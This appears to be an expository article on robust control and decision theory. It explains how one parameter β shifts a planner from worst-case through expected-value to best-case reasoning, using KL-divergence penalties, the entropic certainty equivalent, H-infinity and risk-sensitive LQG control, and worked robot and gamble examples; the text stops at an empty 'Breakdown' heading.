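# Robust control with one parameter that ranges from adversarial to cooperative environments

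## Agents, models and environments that help or hinder

Robust control is the study of how to act well on a model that is partly wrong. It began in engineering, with controllers for aircraft and chemical plants, and economists and artificial intelligence researchers later borrowed its methods for other kinds of agent. Usually the agent is pessimistic and plans as if the world will depart from the model in whatever way hurts most. It can also plan as if the world will follow the model, or as if any departure will help. A single number, β, can set where the agent falls on this range from pessimism to optimism.

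Suppose an engineer trains a wheeled robot in a simulator and then puts it on a real tiled floor. One tile is the goal, some are holes, and most are ordinary tiles where the robot goes where it steers. A few are "chance tiles", which push the robot onto a neighbouring tile with probabilities it does not know. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, tested planners on a simulated floor of this kind, where the goal was worth +1, a hole −1 and each step onto an ordinary tile −0.01. To plan a route, the robot has to assume something about the chance tiles. It may assume that they push it towards a hole, at random, or towards the goal. Assuming that they push towards a hole has a practical use. An agent that knows its simulator is inaccurate can treat the inaccuracies as hostile and prepare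 countermeasures before it meets the real environment, as Ortega and Legg (2018) point out in *Modeling Friends and Foes*.

### The vocabulary

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each available action, in every situation. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Decision theorists mostly maximise utility, while control engineers mostly minimise cost, which is utility with the sign reversed. The nominal model is the probability distribution over outcomes that the agent starts from and may distrust. For the robot, it might be the simulator's setting, in which a chance tile between a hole and the goal pushes the robot toward each with probability one half.

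A Markov decision process is the usual model for planning problems with many steps. It has a set of states (here, the tile under the robot), a set of actions (the four directions), a reward for each move, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. The textbook solution assumes that the agent knows T, but the robot doesn't know T on a chance tile.

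Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, recall an old result of game theory that an agent deciding step by step could equally well choose one complete policy at the start and then follow it. We can therefore treat the robot's problem, for now, as a single choice among routes.

### Three rules for choosing a route

The robot has three routes, and there is no discounting. The long route crosses forty ordinary tiles and no chance tiles, so its payoff is always 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The middle route crosses a chance tile that leaves the robot either five or fifty-five ordinary tiles from the goal, for a payoff of 0.95 or 0.45. The short route is a single chance tile with the goal on one side and a hole on the other.

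| Route | Worst outcome | Average, at one half each | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Middle way | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Short cut | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Write U(x, y) for the utility when the agent takes action x and the outcome is y, and q(y | x) for the nominal model. The three classical planning rules are then

- max-min: choose the x with the largest min over y of U(x, y);
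- expectation: choose the x with the largest Σ q(y | x) U(x, y), summed over y;
- max-max: choose the x with the largest max over y of U(x, y).

On this floor, the robot takes the long route under max-min, the middle route under expectation, and the short cut under max-max.

Each rule fits a different account of who picks the outcome. Under expectation nobody does, and the tile's push is random, with known odds. The other two rules apply when the environment is itself an agent with a utility V, for which Ortega and Lee describe two pure cases. If V = −U, the agent and the environment play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so an environment that serves its own interest picks the agent's worst outcome. If V = U, they play a team game, in which all players have the same utility, and the environment picks the agent's best outcome. In both cases the environment moves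 second, after seeing the agent's route. Ortega and Lee also note that planning depends only on how the outcome enters the sum, not on whether the agent or somebody else makes the choice. A robot that plans by max-max therefore counts the tile's push among its own moves.

Max-min and max-max both ignore the probabilities. Max-min gives a hole that the robot would hit once in a million crossings the same weight as one it would hit every other time, so the robot stays off the tile unless the hole is proven to be out of reach. Expectation uses the probabilities but depends only on the mean, so it ranks a sure 0.70 equal to the middle way's even chance of 0.45 or 0.95. The next section presents a single formula that covers the range between these rules.

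The rules are much older than the robots. Abraham Wald took max-min from von Neumann's game theory and treated nature as the second player. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the competing criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Maskin, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, did the same for refined versions of max-min and max-max under "complete ignorance", when the agent can list the outcomes but has no grounds for any probabilities. Another criterion, which goes back to Laplace, tells an ignorant agent to treat all outcomes as equally likely. Probabilities of one half each can therefore mean either that the robot has watched the tile push ten thousand times and counted, or that it has no idea how likely each outcome is.

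### How far one model lies from another

A planner that leans towards the worst case without going all the way needs a measure of how far it has leaned. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution p and a nominal model q,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take the tile on the short cut. The nominal model q gives the hole and the goal one half each, and a gloomier model p gives the hole 0.9 and the goal 0.1. Then

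D(p ‖ q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

A divergence of 0.368 nats means that, if p is true, each observed push adds 0.368 on average to the log odds of p over q. Ten pushes add 3.68, which multiplies the odds by about 40. A small divergence therefore marks an error the robot could easily have missed in its data, which is the kind a sensible planner should worry about. A model in which a hole is certain diverges from the even-odds model by log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum possible on this tile.

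The divergence is not symmetric; from q to p, it is 0.511 nats instead. It is also infinite whenever p allows an outcome that q rules out, so a planner that measures its distrust this way never considers an event to which its nominal model gives probability zero.

### Why engineers stopped trusting the optimum

By the early 1970s control theory had an elegant method for designing controllers, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes that the system (the "plant") is linear, that the cost is quadratic in the state and the control input, and that the noise is Gaussian, and it finds the controller with the lowest average cost. The results on realistic problems were disappointing. In *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Safonov and Fan (1997) recount a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately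 rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with an appeal to common sense. Safonov and Fan say these designs failed because nobody had asked how large an error in the model the controller could tolerate.

In 1975 P. K. Wong, a master's student at MIT, proved that if the controller can measure the whole state of the system, the optimal design stays stable when the strength of its actuators falls by half or rises without limit. Real controllers can rarely measure the whole state, so they have to estimate it from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee exists for optimal designs that rely on these estimates.

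*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) measures how much gain error the optimal controller tolerates in a version of Doyle's example. The system stays stable only while the plant's gain, the factor that scales the effect of a command, is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times its nominal value. An actuator 0.1 per cent stronger than the model's is enough to make the system unstable. The paper then tests whether reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error without using the model, does any better. A search from 30,000 random starting points found a policy whose objective value was 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum and which tolerated gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109. This range is slightly wider but still too narrow to be practical. This was to be expected, because the search maximised the same average reward on the same nominal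 system, and that reward does not penalise fragility.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions an agent was designed or trained for and those it meets. Venkataraman and Seiler list three ways it can arise: the simulator differs from the real plant, the plant drifts over time, or the engineer trains a controller on one robot and installs it in a thousand others that differ slightly because of manufacturing tolerances. Robust control means designing an agent to behave acceptably across a range of such differences, while accepting somewhat worse average performance.

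### H-infinity control

The best-known method of this kind is H-infinity control. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023), in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I*, state it side by side with LQG, and the two problems differ in one place. Both charge the controller for the state x and the input u at a rate xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set the prices. In LQG the disturbance d is random noise, and the controller minimises the long-run average of the expected charge. In H-infinity control the disturbance is any signal whose energy, the integral of its squared size over time, is at most 1, and the controller minimises the total charge under the worst such signal:

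minimise, over controllers, the maximum over d with ∫ |d|² dt ≤ 1 of ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt.

The disturbance's energy has to be limited because an unlimited disturbance could do unlimited damage. The exact limit doesn't matter, because the system is linear and starts from rest. Doubling the disturbance therefore quadruples both its energy and the penalty, so the controller minimises the ratio between them, which is the largest factor by which the system can amplify the energy that enters it.

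Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, says that the main reason to design for the worst-case disturbance was to keep the system stable when the model is wrong, and concedes that treating noise this way would seem misguided on its own. Few engineers believed that the waves under a submarine really concentrate at the frequency at which it rolls most. An error in the model takes in signals from the system and feeds something back, which acts as a disturbance. If the system multiplies energy by at most g, and the error multiplies it by less than 1/g, then a signal shrinks on every trip round the loop and cannot build up. Designing for the worst-case disturbance gives a controller that keeps g small, so the system stays stable under every model error below a known size.

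### Risk, distrust and opposition

An agent can depart from the average for three different reasons. For example, three robots in front of the short cut could all value it at −0.60, although its mean under the nominal model is 0.

Three robots can value the same tile at −0.60 for different reasons. The first knows that the tile pushes each way half the time, but its owner dislikes a wreck so much that she values the gamble no more than a certain −0.60. This is risk aversion under a trusted model. The second gets its even odds from a simulator of doubtful quality, so it allows for the possibility that the tile sends it into the hole 80 per cent of the time, and computes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60. This is distrust of the model, which Grau-Moya and colleagues distinguish from risk. Distrust concerns the unknown parameters of the environment, while risk concerns the randomness that remains when they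 are known. The third robot shares the floor with another agent, who controls the tile and will send the robot into the hole four times in five after watching it approach. The arithmetic is the same, but the 80 per cent is now a prediction about that agent's behaviour.

All three robots take the same route, but they should respond differently to new data. Suppose they record a thousand pushes, half in each direction. The risk-averse robot learns nothing new and stays at −0.60. The distrustful one should move most of the way back to 0; in the planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues, which updates its beliefs as data arrive, the choice of β stops affecting performance once the data have removed the uncertainty about the model. The robot with an opponent should consider how it was behaving during the recording, because the opponent may push differently once the robot changes its behaviour. Insurance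 helps against risk, measurement helps against ignorance, and secrecy, randomisation or a bargain helps against an opponent.

These cases are often mathematically equivalent. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) reviews results that establish precise equivalences, for linear systems with quadratic costs, between the controllers for a class of H-infinity problems, those for risk-sensitive control (where the designer dislikes variation in the cost) and those for zero-sum games. Nobody could therefore tell from the finished controller alone which problem its designer had in mind. The equivalences are convenient for computation, but they also make it tempting to infer from a proof about a zero-sum game that the real floor contains an opponent, which such a proof cannot establish.

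Whether distrust makes a controller more cautious also depends on what the designer distrusts. *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (2024) describes a middle course between LQG and H-infinity control, in which the designer chooses a set of plausible models, called an ambiguity set, and prepares for the worst one. In *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis*, Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2026) prove that for a linear system whose state the controller can measure, if the designer doubts only the covariance of zero-mean noise, the ordinary average-optimal controller is also optimal for the robust problem. The doubt raises the cost the designer should expect but doesn't change the best action.

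Opposition needs the most care of the three. Ortega and Legg observe that the word "adversary" is clearly justified only in zero-sum games, where the opponent gains what the agent loses. Suppose that a second robot wants to use the chance tile to reach its own charging point. It may push the first robot into the hole or clear of it, depending on which helps it get there, so max-min describes it wrongly. Ortega and Legg therefore define attitudes by their effect on the agent. An adversarial environment lowers the agent's utility, a cooperative one raises it, and an indifferent one behaves without regard to it, whatever the motives, if any. Optimism can be read in the same three ways as pessimism: as a taste for gambles, as a charitable view of what the model leaves out (which reinforcement learning uses to make agents explore), or as a response to an actual partner.

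The agent always maximises utility. A negative attitude parameter β represents an adversarial environment and a positive β a cooperative one, and the assumed outcomes move further from the nominal model as β moves away from zero. β does not specify why they depart from it. The agent plans by expectation as β approaches zero, by max-min as β goes to minus infinity, and by max-max as β goes to plus infinity. Comparing values of β across the literature requires care, because work that minimises cost, as much of control theory does, may attach the opposite sign to the same attitude. The size of β also depends on the units of utility, because β multiplies it. For example, if the goal were worth 100 points instead of 1, with every other reward scaled to match, a β of −2 would have to become −0.02 to describe the same robot.

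## One formula that runs from the worst case to the best case

Suppose an agent has two options. The safe one pays 0.5 for certain. The risky one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, according to the agent's nominal model. The risky option is worth 0 under max-min, 0.6 under expectation and 1 under max-max, so the three classical rules disagree about whether to take it. The formula that joins them is

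F(β) = (1/β) log E[exp(βU)],

where the expectation is under the nominal model. To compute F, replace each payoff U by exp(βU), average the results, take the logarithm and divide by β, which turns the answer back into a payoff. At β = −1 the payoffs 1 and 0 become 0.368 and 1. Their average is 0.6 × 0.368 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.621, whose logarithm is −0.477, so F = 0.477 and the agent prefers the safe option. At β = 2 the same steps give 0.788 and the agent gambles. When β is negative the low payoffs have the larger exponentials and weigh more in the average, and when β is positive the high payoffs do.

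F is a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent values as highly as the gamble. In finance and insurance, it is called the entropic risk measure (*Monotone additive statistics*, 2021), and analysts use it to assess how risky a financial position is. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) identifies it with a difference in free energy, the part of a physical system's energy that is available for work.

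### The same number as a choice among models

Nothing in the formula so far mentions an environment that helps or hinders. It appears when we write F in a second way. Let q be the nominal model, let Z = Σ q(y) exp(βU(y)), so that F(β) = (log Z)/β, and define the tilted distribution

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(βU(y)) / Z,

which is the nominal model reweighted by exp(βU). Taking logarithms and solving for U gives

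U(y) = F(β) + (1/β) log [p\*(y) / q(y)].

Now average both sides under any other model p. The average of log [p\*/q] under p equals D(p ‖ q) − D(p ‖ p\*), where D is the KL divergence, and so

E_p[U] − (1/β) D(p ‖ q) = F(β) − (1/β) D(p ‖ p\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions coincide. If β is negative, the last term adds something to F unless p = p\*. If β is positive, it subtracts something. Therefore

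- for β < 0, F(β) = min over p of { E_p[U] + D(p ‖ q)/|β| };
- for β > 0, F(β) = max over p of { E_p[U] − D(p ‖ q)/β };

and in both cases the tilted distribution is the only p that attains the optimum. This is the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves the pessimistic half in one line by much the same route, and Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, state both halves together.

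In the pessimistic half, an imaginary opponent picks the model the agent faces. The opponent wants a low expected payoff but incurs a penalty of 1/|β| units of utility for every nat by which the model departs from the nominal one. When β is close to zero, the penalty is large, so the opponent barely changes the model. In the optimistic half, an imaginary helper incurs the same penalty to raise the payoff. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets the penalty as a degree of trust. The agent has a best guess but also considers other models, which it finds less plausible the further they are from that guess.

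For the risky option the results are as follows.

| β | Value F | Tilted chance of winning | Divergence from nominal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.092 | 0.00007 | 0.916 |
| −2 | 0.366 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| −1 | 0.477 | 0.356 | 0.121 |
| −0.81 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.917 | 0.259 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.99997 | 0.510 |

At β = −1, for example, the opponent lowers the chance of winning to 0.356 and incurs a penalty of 0.121 for doing so. The sum is 0.477.

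The agent switches to the safe option where F = 0.5. Setting z = exp(β/2) turns this condition into 0.6z² − z + 0.4 = 0, whose roots are 1 (the trivial case β = 0) and 2/3. The switch is therefore at β = 2 ln(2/3), about −0.81, where the tilted chance of winning is exactly 0.4. An agent who believed the chance was 0.4 would value the gamble at 0.4 and refuse it, switching instead at a chance of 0.5. Here the gamble is worth 0.1 more because F also includes the opponent's penalty for tilting the distribution, which is 0.081 nats multiplied by 1.23 per nat. The agent therefore plans for the tilted distribution but does not quite believe it. At a tilted chance of 0.45 it still gambles, because the penalty keeps F above 0.5.

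### The two ends and the middle

Why does F run all the way from the minimum to the maximum? For negative β, the exponential of the worst payoff is the largest, so Z is at most exp(β min U), and it is at least q(worst) exp(β min U), the worst outcome's own contribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

min U ≤ F(β) ≤ min U + log(1/q(worst)) / |β|.

The gap between F and the minimum of U closes as β goes to minus infinity. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that F tends to the maximum as β goes to plus infinity. When β is near zero, log E[exp(βU)] is approximately β E[U], so F tends to the mean.

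The bound also shows how quickly pessimism sets in, which depends on the probability of the worst outcome. Suppose the robot hits the hole once in a million crossings, with a payoff of −1, and otherwise reaches the goal, with a payoff of 1. At β = −5, the crossing has a value of 0.996 and the tilted chance of the hole is about 2 per cent. At β = −10, the value is 0.38 and the tilted chance is 99.8 per cent. The change happens near β = −7, where |β| times the loss of 2 is about log(1,000,000) = 13.8. A designer using F has to decide how large a loss must be for a one-in-a-million chance of it to matter.

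F also reproduces the three classical choices in order when applied to the robot's three routes. The robot goes the long way round when β is below about −3.6, takes the middle way when β is between there and about 3.4, and takes the short cut when β is higher.

### What a small β does

For β near zero we can expand the exponential as 1 + βU + β²U²/2 and the logarithm of 1 + x as x − x²/2. Collecting terms and dividing by β leaves

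F(β) ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance.

A slightly pessimistic agent therefore subtracts |β|/2 from an option's expected payoff for each unit of variance, and a slightly optimistic one adds the same amount. The risky option's variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the approximation at β = −1 is 0.48, close to the exact value of 0.477. The safe option has no variance and is worth 0.5 at every β. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on five ways to rank uncertain plans, notes that the approximation is exact when the payoff follows a normal distribution.

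Otherwise the mean-variance approximation fails badly when β is far from 0. At β = −10 it values the risky option at 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, although the option cannot pay less than 0. F itself stays between the worst and best payoffs because it depends on the whole distribution. The next term in the expansion is β²/6 times the third cumulant, which is positive for gambles with a small chance of a large win and negative for those with a small chance of a large loss. Since β² is positive for either sign of β, this term makes both optimists and pessimists favour the first kind of gamble over the second, even though they disagree about spread.

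These features come from measuring distance by KL divergence. If the opponent's penalty is based instead on the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared differences between the models, the value is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance, as long as the best payoff is not too far above the mean. Hashidate proves that within a broad family of divergences that includes both, only KL gives the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

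### A price or a budget

The opponent in F can depart from the nominal model as far as it likes if it pays. A designer could instead set a limit: the opponent may choose any model within η nats of the nominal one, free of charge, and nothing further away. The agent then values an option at

K(η) = min over p of E_p[U], subject to D(p ‖ q) ≤ η.

Economists call rankings by F (with β negative) multiplier preferences and rankings by K constraint preferences.

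A Lagrange multiplier links the budget problem to the penalty problem. To minimise E_p[U] within the budget η, one minimises E_p[U] + θ (D(p ‖ q) − η) and adjusts θ until the solution just uses up the budget. For a fixed θ, this is the penalty problem with |β| = 1/θ, so the solution is again a tilted distribution. The multiplier is the rate at which the worst-case expected utility falls as the budget grows. In QuantEcon's example of a gamble with even odds between utilities of log 2 and 0, a budget of 0.25 nats has a multiplier of 0.42 and so gives the same worst-case model as β = −2.4. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues express the link as a pair of transforms that recover each value function from the other. They remark that some of these problems are easier to solve and others easier to interpret.

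A fixed penalty rate for changing the model matches a fixed limit on the change only for one option at a time. At β = −1, the opponent changes the model by 0.121 nats for the risky option and not at all for the safe one, where a change would achieve nothing. If the risky option's payoff were 2 instead of 1, the change would be 0.394 nats, and if it were 0.1, about 0.001. For small β, the change is approximately β²/2 times the variance of the payoff.

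Whether the agent has a budget or a penalty affects its choices. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) proves that under a small budget η, the worst case is approximately the mean minus √(2η) standard deviations. The deduction therefore grows with the standard deviation, whereas in the penalty form it grows with the variance. Suppose that the agent may take any share of the gamble and keep the rest safe. Halving the share halves both the gain in the mean and the standard deviation. An agent therefore refuses every share if its budget is above 0.0204 nats, the amount needed to bring the chance of winning down to 0.5. Under the penalty form, an agent with β = −1 refuses the whole gamble but accepts any share below 81 per cent, because a small enough share has hardly any variance. In QuantEcon's graphs, this difference appears as a kink in the indifference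 curves of constraint preferences where the payoff is certain.

A budget is easier to justify from data than a penalty, because the designer can ask which models the evidence has not yet ruled out. But it treats a model just inside the limit as no less plausible than the nominal one, and a model just outside it as impossible. The penalty avoids this sharp cutoff and is easier to compute, which is why applied work mostly uses it, according to Strzalecki. It also respects the sure-thing principle, which says that outcomes where two plans have the same payoff should not affect the choice between them. Such outcomes add equal terms to both plans' averages of exponentials, so they cancel when the plans are compared. Under a budget, they can affect the choice because they change how the opponent allocates its nats.

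### Hurwicz's weighted average

There is an older and simpler way to put pessimism on a dial. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed valuing an option at

w × (best payoff) + (1 − w) × (worst payoff),

with the same weight w, between 0 and 1, for every option. Like F, it runs from max-min (w = 0) to max-max (w = 1). The usual letter for the weight is α, and some authors attach it to the worst case instead.

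Under this rule the risky option scores w and the safe one scores 0.5, so the agent gambles whenever w is above 0.5. The 0.6 chance of winning doesn't affect the score. An agent with w = 0.4 would value the gamble at 0.4 whether the chance of winning were 0.99 or 0.01, whereas F at β = −1 would be 0.983 in the first case and 0.006 in the second. Intermediate payoffs don't affect the score either, so an option that could pay 0, 0.9 or 1 gets the same score as one that could pay 0, 0.1 or 1.

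Hurwicz meant the rule for agents who have no probabilities at all, and such agents have a reason to ignore everything between the best and worst cases. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, try to characterise complete ignorance by the properties a choice should have. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that, under a few mild-looking axioms, the choice can depend only on the best and worst cases. Suppose there are three states of the world, and one option pays 1 only in the third while another pays 1 only in the first and second. Each option pays the same in the first state as in the second, so an ignorant agent should be free to merge those two states. Each option then pays 1 in one of two states, and since the labels of the states carry no information, the agent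 must be indifferent between the options, even though one pays in two of the original three states and the other in only one.

The same post warns that the axioms come close to contradicting each other. They do if the agent must also prefer an option that is better in some states and worse in none. An agent that prefers winning in two states to winning in one has started to count states, which is close to assigning them probabilities.

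A later version of the rule uses probabilities again. The agent names a set of models and takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility in the set, with weight w on the highest. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) applies it to partly known probabilities, and *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts it because it needs only the ambiguity set, with no prior or penalty function. If the chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.8, the gamble is worth 0.4 + 0.4w, and the agent takes it when w is above 0.25. The rule suits an agent who can state a range but no best guess. If the agent does have a best guess, such as 0.6, the rule ignores it and uses only the range.

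### β depends on the units of utility

Ortega and Lee describe β as controlling the conversion from units of information to units of utility, so a designer who changes the units of utility has to rescale β to match. Otherwise, the agent's choices change. If the agent that is indifferent at β = −0.81 recorded its payoffs in cents, it would value the gamble, which pays either 100 or 0, at only 1.1 cents, compared with 50 for certain. Hurwicz's w and a budget in nats don't have this problem, because multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies the gamble's value under either one by 100 and leaves every choice the same.

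If this is a complaint about notation, it is easy to answer. Conversion rates always have units, and a designer can report β times the range of payoffs, or the tilted probability of some familiar event, instead of β alone. Adding a constant to every payoff raises F by the same constant, so it does no harm.

A harder problem remains when the units stay fixed and the stakes change. At β = −1, the tilted chance of winning is 0.576 when the prize is 0.1, 0.356 when it is 1 and 0.00007 when it is 10. This is reasonable if β represents dislike of risk, since people worry more about large gambles, but odd if it represents distrust of the model, since the evidence for the 0.6 is the same whatever the prize. The defence is that the opponent gains more from changing the model when the prize is larger, and a designer needs protection most where errors do the most harm. That is a sensible way to decide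 how cautious to be, but it means that β alone does not measure how wrong the agent thinks the model might be.

### One number for every kind of doubt

People often trust one source of uncertainty and distrust another. Strzalecki illustrates this with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, which suggests that they treat the colours as equally likely in both. Yet most would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. An agent that applies β = −1 to everything values a bet that pays 1 at 0.380 on either urn, so it doesn't prefer the known one. To have that preference, it must exempt the known urn from the tilt and value a bet on it at 0.5. Reproducing the preference therefore requires choosing which uncertainties the opponent can tilt,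 as well as the size of β.

The risky option shows that this decision can change the agent's choice. Suppose its 0.6 chance of winning is the average of two models that the agent considers equally likely, one giving 0.9 and the other 0.3. If β = −1 applies to the final outcome, the gamble is worth 0.477 as before and the agent refuses it. If β applies only to the question of which model is right, as in the planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the agent first computes the ordinary means 0.9 and 0.3 and then applies F to them. With the same β and nominal probabilities, the gamble is now worth 0.556 and the agent accepts it.

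An agent might doubt both the individual models and the weights it puts on them, to different degrees. Hashidate analyses this case with a separate penalty for departing from each. If the two penalties are equal, the calculation reduces to F with the averaged model as the nominal one. If they differ, no single β and nominal model can represent the agent across all options. To a close approximation, the agent behaves as if its β were an average of the two, weighted by how much of an option's variance comes from disagreement between the models. That share differs between options.

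The error from using a single β can be small. In Hashidate's example, two economic forecasts agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree about booms and crashes. With a β of −1 for doubt within each forecast and −1/3 for doubt about their weights, the agent acts as if β were −1 when betting on a normal year and −0.94 when betting on a boom, where disagreement accounts for a tenth of the variance. But disagreement accounts for three eighths of the variance in the gamble where the models put the chance of winning at 0.9 and 0.3. With the same two settings, the agent takes that gamble because it is worth 0.509, but refuses a gamble where every model puts the chance at 0.6, because it is worth 0.477. Both gambles have the same prize and nominal odds, so no single β applied to those odds can produce both choices.

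## Control with an exponential cost

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, introduced both negative and positive β to control theory. The paper kept the linear system and Gaussian noise of LQG control but changed the objective. Let C be the total quadratic cost of a run, so that the agent's utility is U = −C. An LQG controller minimises the average of C. When β is negative, the new controller minimises the average of exp(|β|C), and when β is positive, it maximises the average of exp(−βC). Both are equivalent to maximising the certainty equivalent (1/β) log E[exp(βU)].

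Jacobson found that the best controller in both problems is linear, as in LQG control, so the command is a fixed multiple of the state. An LQG designer can compute the best controller as if there were no noise, a property called certainty equivalence (unrelated to the certainty equivalent of a gamble). This fails with an exponential cost, because the multiple then depends on the covariance of the noise. Jacobson also showed that each controller solves a game without randomness, in which a second player pushes the state in place of the noise. The game is noncooperative for negative β and cooperative for positive β.

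### How the noise becomes a second player

A one-step example shows where the second player comes from. The state is a number x, the controller adds a command u, and noise adds w, which has mean 0 and variance 1, so the next state is x + u + w. The cost is u²/2 + (x + u + w)²/2. The state before the noise acts is m = x + u.

For negative β the controller needs the average of exp(|β|(m + w)²/2) over w, whose density is proportional to exp(−w²/2). The product of the two is the exponential of |β|(m + w)²/2 − w²/2. As long as |β| is below 1, this is a bell-shaped hump as a function of w, and the area under such a hump is its height times a width that doesn't depend on m. Minimising the area is therefore the same as minimising the height. The controller can forget the average and act as if w always took the value that maximises

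(m + w)²/2 − w²/(2|β|).

That is the problem of an opponent who wants a high cost but is penalized for pushing. The quantity w²/2 is the KL divergence between noise with mean w and noise with mean 0, so the penalty is the familiar 1/|β| per nat. For positive β, the hump peaks where (m + w)²/2 + w²/(2β) is smallest, and the second player becomes a helper whose effort is added to the cost that both players minimize.

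Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalised this result and showed that a modified certainty equivalence still holds. The designer may still replace the noise with a single value, but that value is the one the second player would choose, not the mean. Whittle interpreted the two signs as pessimism and optimism. A pessimist expects the noise to hurt performance and an optimist expects it to help, even though both know that its mean is zero. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, describes the pessimistic case as a hedge against the most damaging noise.

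The argument extends to controllers that add their own noise. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) studies a controller that randomises its commands to learn about a poorly known system. In the resulting game, the opponent can shift the means of both this exploration noise and the natural noise. The penalty for each shift is inversely proportional to that noise's variance, so wider exploration lowers the opponent's penalty for a given shift in the exploration noise.

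### The recursion that gives the controller

With many steps and many state variables the designer works backwards from the end. Let the state follow x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where w has covariance W, and let each step cost (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)/2. Suppose that the cost from the next step onwards is xᵀPx/2 plus a constant. The matrix P then records how expensive each direction of the state will be later. One step back, the designer computes

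1. P̃ = (P⁻¹ + βW)⁻¹,
2. K = −(R + BᵀP̃B)⁻¹ BᵀP̃A,
3. P_new = Q + KᵀRK + (A + BK)ᵀ P̃ (A + BK),

uses the command u = Kx, and repeats the procedure with P_new in place of P. Steps 2 and 3 are the Riccati recursion of ordinary LQG control. Step 2 balances the price of a command now, R, against the future cost it saves. Step 3 adds up the charge for the present state, the charge for the command, and the future cost of wherever the command leads.

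Only step 1, where β enters, is new. It replaces the future cost matrix P with P̃, which includes the second player's response. For negative β, P̃ is larger than P, so the controller penalizes deviations more than their actual cost warrants, especially in directions where the noise is strong and the opponent can push with little penalty. For positive β, P̃ is smaller than P. Shaiju and Petersen's *Formulas for Discrete Time LQR, LQG, LEQG and Minimax LQG Optimal Control* gives the recursion in this compact form, with the opposite sign for the parameter. The constant in the cost also changes with β, but it does not affect the commands.

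In the one-step example every constant is 1, so P̃ = 1/(1 + β) and the gain K is −1/(2 + β). Starting from x = 1:

| β | P̃ | Gain K | Average next state | Next state the controller plans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 10 | −0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| −0.5 | 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The cooperative controller applies less control because its design assumes that the noise will help. At β = 1, it moves the state from 1 to 2/3, and the noise is assumed to move it further to 1/3. At β = −0.5, the noise is assumed to push the state away from zero, so the controller applies more control to limit the resulting cost. It moves the state to 1/3, and the assumed noise pushes it back to 2/3. If the noise actually has mean zero, both assumptions are wrong, and each controller has an average cost of 0.778 in this example, compared with 0.750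 for the controller with β = 0.

Pessimism therefore makes this kind of controller act more forcefully. Vitale finds the same effect in two economic models. A pessimistic central bank changes interest rates more aggressively in response to inflation, which makes inflation less volatile. A pessimistic monopolist produces more than a neutral one, accepting lower average profits because they vary less. In all these cases the opponent can only disturb the state, and a strong response limits the damage.

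### Breakdown

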